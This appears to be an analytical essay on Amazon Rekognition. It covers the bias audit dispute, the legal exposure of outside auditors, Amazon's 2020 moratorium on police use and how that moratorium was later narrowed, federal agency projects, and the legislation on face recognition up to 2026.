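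Punke accused the auditors of refusing to release their "training data", but they had not trained anything, so he presumably meant the test photographs. According to Biometric Update's *Group of researchers calls for Amazon to stop selling biometric Rekognition*, the signatories of the open letter replied that the photographs were available under licence, and that IBM and Microsoft, which could not license them, had built similar sets from the published description and got comparable results. Amazon could also have built its own set from that description.

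Punke was still partly right, because a licence that large companies cannot accept is a real restriction. But the auditors had a good reason to withhold the photographs, since a company that has the test can train its product to pass it. Wood also said that the researchers had not taken up Amazon's offers to collaborate. He did not explain how Amazon had tried to reproduce their results.

### Amazon's own tests

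In one of two internal tests that Wood reported, AWS ran gender classification with the latest version of Rekognition on more than 12,000 images of men and women from six ethnic groups: South Asian, Hispanic, East Asian, Caucasian, African American and Middle Eastern. AWS found "no significant difference in accuracy" between the groups. Wood gave no error rates and did not identify the photographs. He also did not state the threshold for this test, though he criticised the auditors for not stating theirs.

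This is some evidence that the product had improved. If Rekognition had still mislabelled 31% of African American women and almost no African American men, the error rate for the whole group would have been about 16%, which should have stood out. But a smaller gap between women and men could have gone unnoticed. An error rate of 5% for the women and zero for the men averages 2.5%, and results broken down only by ethnicity wouldn't show that all the errors were among women.

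Ethnicity is also a poor substitute for skin type. A category such as Hispanic or South Asian includes people with very different skin types, so its average can hide failures on the darkest faces. The open letter made this objection, and Buolamwini complained that nobody could assess the test without knowing who was in the photographs. To answer the audit, Amazon would have had to report a separate error rate for darker-skinned women and the share of answers it had discarded.

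The other test did concern recognition. AWS compared photographs from parliamentary websites with a million images from a public dataset called MegaFace and found no false matches at 99% confidence. This result is more relevant to the police, but it is incomplete, because raising a threshold reduces false matches and increases missed ones. Grother and colleagues recommend reporting both kinds of error for each demographic group at the same threshold. Wood reported only false matches, for everyone together, at a threshold that Washington County did not use.

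### What Amazon did while it disputed the audit

Hao reports that while Amazon was publicly dismissing the research, it was privately spending money to address the problems. It hired someone to lead its work on fairness, funded a research grant with the National Science Foundation (NSF), and released a new version of Rekognition that responded to the audit. She attributes this to Raji.

Amazon's release of a new version is the easiest point to confirm. Wood described the November 2018 update, and in April 2019 Biometric Update noted another recent one. It is harder to say whether the audit prompted either update. The November update came before the audit was published but after Buolamwini had written to Amazon.

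The grant was also real, but broader than Hao's account suggests. In March 2019 the NSF and Amazon announced a joint programme on fairness in AI, to which each would contribute up to $10 million over three years. It funded university research on fairness in general, so it is weak evidence that Amazon accepted the findings about Rekognition. The claim about the fairness lead rests on Raji's word, and Hao gives no name or date.

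### Access and legal protection for outside auditors

Raji and Buolamwini could test Rekognition without Amazon's permission, but doing so was legally risky. An auditor who used a product in ways its maker had not advertised could break the terms of service and perhaps the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking.

American courts have since reduced that risk. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), a case brought by researchers who wanted to test job sites for discrimination, a federal district court held that breaking a website's terms of service is not in itself a crime under the Act. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court limited one of the Act's main offences to people who enter parts of a computer that are off limits to them. The Justice Department told prosecutors in 2022 not to charge good-faith security research, but a test for bias may not qualify.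 In October 2024 the Librarian of Congress refused to exempt research on bias in generative AI from the copyright rules against breaking digital locks. A company can still close an auditor's account or sue for breach of contract.

The European Union has done more to give researchers access. Since October 2025, approved researchers have been able to request internal data from the largest online platforms and search engines under the Digital Services Act, but this does not cover face recognition services for police.

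By then, Raji and Buolamwini had argued for a different approach in *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), written with Sasha Costanza-Chock. The paper recommended that the law require independent audits against defined standards and the disclosure of their main findings. *Outsider Oversight* (2022), by Raji and three other researchers, looked at auditing in fields such as finance and environmental regulation and concluded that audits were unlikely to hold companies to account without institutions to support outside auditors.

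None of these legal changes lets an auditor see how a police department uses the software. Anyone with an AWS account could test Rekognition at any threshold, but could not find out which threshold a sheriff had chosen or how often deputies rejected a wrong face. Buolamwini told Congress in 2019 that American police departments did not report how their systems performed in practice, but in Britain, South Wales Police had disclosed a false positive rate of 91%. Punke had urged police to publish regular reports on their use of face recognition. His guidelines asked them to describe their uses and safeguards but did not mention error rates.

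## Why Amazon stopped, and what the pause changed

On 25 May 2020 a white police officer in Minneapolis killed George Floyd by kneeling on his neck for several minutes, even after Floyd had stopped moving. Protests against racism and police violence spread across the United States. For the next two weeks Amazon announced no change to its sales of Rekognition.

On Monday 8 June, Democrats in Congress introduced the Justice in Policing Act, a police reform bill. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, wrote to five of its sponsors the same day, according to News India Times' *CEO of IBM Arvind Krishna tells Congress his company will no longer*. He told them that IBM had stopped offering general-purpose facial recognition and analysis software. He also condemned the use of such software, "including facial recognition technology offered by other vendors", for mass surveillance or racial profiling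 (Meyer, 2020, *IBM pulls out of facial recognition, fearing racial profiling and mass surveillance*). IBM did not cut off its existing clients, according to ASIS International's *IBM Discontinues Facial Recognition Business to Advance Racial Equality*.

Amazon announced its one-year pause on Wednesday 10 June. The next day Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, said his company would not sell facial recognition to American police departments without "a national law in place, grounded in human rights", as quoted in Reason's *Microsoft and Amazon Adopt Temporary Bans on Police Use*. Microsoft would therefore wait until Congress passed such a law, however long that took.

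### What Amazon promised

In two short paragraphs, Amazon announced "a one-year moratorium on police use of Amazon's facial recognition technology". Organisations such as Thorn, the International Center for Missing and Exploited Children and Marinus Analytics could keep using Rekognition to rescue trafficking victims and find missing children. Amazon hoped a year would give Congress time to pass "appropriate rules", and offered to help.

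Amazon did not define "police". Reporters asked whether the ban covered federal law enforcement agencies, and the company did not answer, according to an Associated Press report in Courthouse News.

Amazon soon narrowed the promise. Computer Weekly's *Amazon defends facial-recognition tech sale to FBI despite moratorium* found that archived copies of Amazon's terms of service from 24 June do not mention the pause. The pause appears in a copy from 26 June, already limited to criminal investigations. The table compares the announcement with AWS's terms, last updated in May 2026.

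| | Announcement, 10 June 2020 | Terms of service, May 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Customers affected | Police | Police departments |
| Use prohibited | Facial recognition | Face comparison in criminal investigations |
| Exemption | Groups that rescue trafficking victims and find missing children | Any use to identify or locate missing persons |
| Duration | One year | No end date |

The pause may not cover federal agencies, because of how AWS words its terms. In one section, AWS sets rules for any "Law Enforcement Agency", which it defines as a government body whose main work is criminal investigation, apprehension and prosecution. That surely includes the FBI. In the next section, AWS applies the pause to "police departments", which it does not define. A lawyer could argue that AWS chose the narrower phrase deliberately, and that federal agencies may compare faces as long as they follow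 the rules for law enforcement agencies.

Those rules are fairly light. A trained person must examine the evidence independently before acting on a match in a way that could affect someone's civil liberties. An agency must publicly describe how it uses facial recognition and its safeguards. Except in emergencies, it also needs a court order or other independent review before it tracks a particular person over time. The section on law enforcement does not mention the 99% confidence threshold that Amazon had accused the ACLU of ignoring, although a general clause requires customers to comply with AWS's technical documentation.

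### Why June 2020?

Amazon did not explain the timing of its decision, according to KSTP's *Amazon bans police use of its face recognition for a year*. The company said only that it had long wanted regulation and that Congress "in recent days" seemed ready to provide some.

Amazon had wanted rules of some kind, and had published its own proposals in February 2019. In its 2022 proxy statement, Amazon told shareholders that in early 2020, before the pause, it had consulted police customers and civil society groups and rewritten its legal terms for law enforcement. But this suggests that Amazon was presumably planning to keep its police customers. In February 2020 Andy Jassy, then head of AWS, was still defending the sales. He said that most police departments followed Amazon's guidance and that Amazon would cut off any that used the service irresponsibly, according to CRN's *AWS Bans Cops From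 Using Rekognition For One Year*.

Congress was already considering several bills to restrict face recognition when the newsletter item *Amazon Prepares for a Crackdown* discussed Amazon's proposals, but Amazon kept selling the technology to police. The police reform bill was also a poor reason to expect thorough regulation. The version the House passed in 2021 would have banned facial recognition in police body cameras but not in other cameras (AI Business, 2021). Amazon's explanation therefore makes sense only if the protests had convinced the company that Congress would go much further.

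The two years of research and pressure that Hao describes don't explain the timing of the pause either. By the end of May 2020, Amazon had been disputing the audit for 16 months and had made only minor concessions to the campaign. No new finding about Rekognition came out in early June. Kade Crockford of the ACLU of Massachusetts told Salon (2020) that when the ACLU first asked Amazon to stop, "we didn't expect them to agree".

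But the protests alone don't explain why Amazon paused police use of Rekognition in particular. People were marching against police violence, and Amazon had other dealings with the police. Salon reported that Ring, Amazon's doorbell-camera company, had advised officers on how to get customers to share their videos. The ACLU responded to the pause by asking Amazon to stop selling Ring and similar surveillance systems too, but Amazon had made no concession on those. One plausible reason is that campaigners had spent two years explaining what was wrong with Rekognition and had a specific demand ready when the politics changed. This is probably the best argument for Hao's account.

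A more cynical explanation is that Amazon had little revenue to lose. Evan Greer of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, called the pause "nothing more than a public relations stunt", as Fortune (2020) reported. If other departments paid as little as Washington County's $7 a month, Amazon could get credit for a sacrifice while giving up almost nothing. But if Amazon had only wanted good headlines in June 2020, it could have let the pause expire a year later, and it didn't. Even if Greer was right about the motive, her view is compatible with Hao's, because companies stage gestures like this in response to pressure.

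Mutale Nkonde's explanation fits the dates most closely, since Amazon acted two days after IBM. According to the Berkman Klein Center, she thought IBM's letter "really shifted the landscape" because it went to Congress while Congress was considering police reform. IBM was a small player with little to lose, but once it had called the technology dangerous, its rivals had to explain why they were still selling it. However, Krishna was reacting to the same events as everyone else, and he named George Floyd, Ahmaud Arbery and Breonna Taylor in his letter. Amazon may also have decided before he sent it. The letter could explain why Amazon acted that week, but it probably would not have had the same effect in February.

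In Hao's article, Crockford and Raji both emphasize the protests. A year later Crockford and Takei, writing for the ACLU, credited years of advocacy as well as the marches. It seems that the protests made Amazon act and that the campaign strongly influenced what it chose to give up. We can't tell from public evidence how much the low cost of giving it up contributed to that choice.

Internal documents could settle some of this. A draft of Amazon's statement from before 8 June would show that IBM's letter was not the trigger. Sales figures for police customers would show how much money Amazon gave up, and records of its contacts with congressional offices would help test its explanation. None of this material seems to be public. Most of the documents that have come out, such as the Orlando police records discussed in Privacy SOS's *Documents shed light on how Amazon is shaping public discourse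 about Rekognition*, concern customers and date from before the pause.

The pause looks more like a hurried response to events than a planned appeal to Congress, though the evidence is slight. Amazon had consulted police customers about its new terms only months earlier, but a spokesman for Washington County's sheriff said on the afternoon of 10 June that his office had just learned of the pause, according to Government Technology. Amazon then took at least two weeks to add the pause to its terms of service. It may, however, have kept the decision from police simply to prevent leaks.

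### The extension and the federal projects

On 18 May 2021, about three weeks before the pause was due to end, Amazon extended it "until further notice", according to Reuters' *Amazon extends moratorium on police use of facial recognition software* (2021). The Associated Press reported that Amazon gave no reason. Congress had passed no rules in the meantime, so the extension is at least consistent with what Amazon had said in 2020. Caitlin Seeley George of Fight for the Future counted it as a victory for the campaign but told the Daily Dot that Amazon "could change its mind tomorrow".

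In January 2024 reporters noticed that the Justice Department had added an FBI project called Tyr to its public inventory of AI uses. The FBI was at the "initiation" stage of using Rekognition, according to FedScoop's *Justice Department discloses FBI project with Amazon Rekognition tool*. The department wrote that the FBI would customise the software to find "nudity, weapons, explosives, and other identifying information" in images and videos it had lawfully acquired, but did not mention facial recognition.

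Amazon replied that "to suggest we have relaxed this moratorium is false" and that nothing in the inventory showed the FBI violating it. It pointed out that Rekognition has many features that do not involve faces. Computer Weekly then asked whether the pause applied to federal agencies and whether Amazon had blocked the FBI from the face-matching functions. Amazon answered neither question, and the FBI declined to comment.

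The inventory entry is real, but it doesn't show that Amazon broke its promise. Amazon's denial would be true if the FBI was looking only for weapons and nudity, or if it was matching faces but Amazon didn't count the FBI as a police department. Nextgov had reported in 2019 that the FBI was testing Rekognition's face matching on surveillance video.

Rekognition's function is clearer in a later project. FedScoop's *DOJ ramps up AI for legal work, crime predictions, surveillance, inventory shows* reports that the US Marshals Service listed the software in the Justice Department's 2025 inventory as a tool it was developing or acquiring. It would compare new prisoners' faces with those already in the Marshals' records, to avoid creating two records for the same person. AWS did not comment on whether this would violate the pause. It probably wouldn't, because checking for duplicate records is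 not obviously a criminal investigation, and the Marshals may not be a "police department" either. But the software would still be matching faces against existing records, much as it did in Washington County.

Charles Forrest, a former Amazon employee who sued the company, alleged that it had sold Rekognition to British law enforcement. Documents from his case describe searches of millions of police mug shots. Biometric Update had not verified the documents, and its article *AWS says it’s keeping its word on cops’ use of Rekognition* noted that some of them seemed to count any use of AWS as a use of Rekognition. Amazon denied breaching the pause.

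The pause was still in AWS's terms in May 2026. AWS had also stopped offering Rekognition's streaming-video feature to new customers on 30 April, according to its *Amazon Rekognition feature availability changes*. Real-time video search was the use that had most alarmed the campaigners in 2018, but AWS gave no policing-related reason for the change. Recent users kept their access, and AWS directed others to guidance on analysing video frames as still images.

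### Police use without Amazon

American police kept using face recognition after Amazon stopped selling it to them. Specialist suppliers had more police customers than Amazon even before the pause, and some have since become controversial themselves. The US Marshals use Clearview AI, which has collected billions of photographs from the internet without asking the people in them. In 2025 the FBI started about five AI projects meant to produce leads from suggested facial matches and other data, and it was already using four of them in operations, according to FedScoop's *FBI expands AI-powered biometric, facial recognition capabilities, inventory shows*. The FBI did not name most of the vendors of its high-impact systems, so outsiders still can't tell who dominates the market.

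Police and the companies that supply them argue that the benefits justify continued use. Jassy said that facial recognition had reunited hundreds of missing children with their families and saved hundreds of trafficking victims, and that people who misuse a technology should be held responsible. Washington County's officials credited it with dozens of arrests. The Justice Department says that a Clearview result is only an "investigative lead" and that investigators must corroborate it before acting. Amazon's withdrawal may also have pushed some departments towards less scrupulous companies.

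This argument deserves some weight, particularly for missing children, where a wrong lead usually does less harm than in a criminal case. But it relies on successes counted by people with an interest in the technology, and there is no comparable count of failures. Jassy's assurance that most departments followed the guidance is hard to believe, because Amazon would not say whether it tracked its customers' settings.

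The rule about leads has also failed to prevent wrongful arrests. The ACLU sued over two more arrests that followed incorrect matches, one in Maryland in April 2026 and one in Florida in June, according to Mills (2026), in *Facial Recognition Moratorium Act Reintroduced*. Writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Guariglia (2025) argued in *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* that the technology is too dangerous in police hands whether or not it is accurate.

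Congress has still not passed a general law on police use of face recognition. A few weeks after Amazon announced the pause, four members introduced a bill that would have effectively banned government use nationwide (Common Dreams, 2021). Sponsors introduced a new version on 25 September 2026. It would bar federal agencies from acquiring biometric surveillance systems unless Congress explicitly authorised them, and would withhold some federal grants from states without similar bans (Kimery, 2026, *US lawmakers revive broader federal biometric surveillance moratorium*).

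Some states have set their own rules, so what police may do with a match depends heavily on where they work. Washington, where Amazon has its headquarters, passed a law in March 2020 that required human review of important decisions and, in most cases, a warrant for ongoing surveillance. Maine banned most government use in 2021, with exceptions for serious crimes. Maryland barred police in 2024 from relying on a match alone to establish probable cause, and limited searches to certain crimes.

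### Crockford's and Whittaker's predictions

Crockford feared that Amazon would wait for the protests to fade and then resume selling Rekognition to the police. Biometric Update's *Short Amazon's facial recognition ban* also predicted, in February 2021, that sales would resume. It portrayed Jassy, whom Amazon had just chosen as its next chief executive, as impatient to restart them. But the ban on police departments comparing faces in criminal investigations was still in force nearly six years after the announcement, so Crockford was too pessimistic on the main point.

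Amazon did give itself more room, but it did this by changing the wording of the pause, and much sooner than Crockford expected. Within about two weeks, while the protests were still in the news, it limited the pause to criminal investigations. It then left unclear for years whether the pause covered federal agencies. Amazon may also have kept the pause partly because critics feared it would end and were watching for that.

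Meredith Whittaker argued in Hao's article that binding rules are necessary because companies should not govern themselves. Buolamwini likewise wrote in an email to Consumer Reports that "we cannot rely on self-regulation". Amazon's record is better than this view might suggest, since no one has shown that it broke the pause as the company defines it, and Congress produced nothing to replace the pause in that time.

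But Amazon alone decides what the pause means, and nobody outside the company can check whether it is keeping to it. According to Biometric Update, Amazon's first response to Forrest's allegation centred on the pause not being a legal obligation. The pause also applies only to Amazon, so it could not stop the FBI or a local police department from buying face recognition from another company. Whittaker was right that only a law could do that.

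Laws and regulations need enforcement too. Federal agencies had until April 2026 to complete a set of risk-management steps for their high-impact AI systems. When the Justice Department published its 2025 inventory shortly before that deadline, the FBI had not completed these steps for any of the high-impact systems it was already using.
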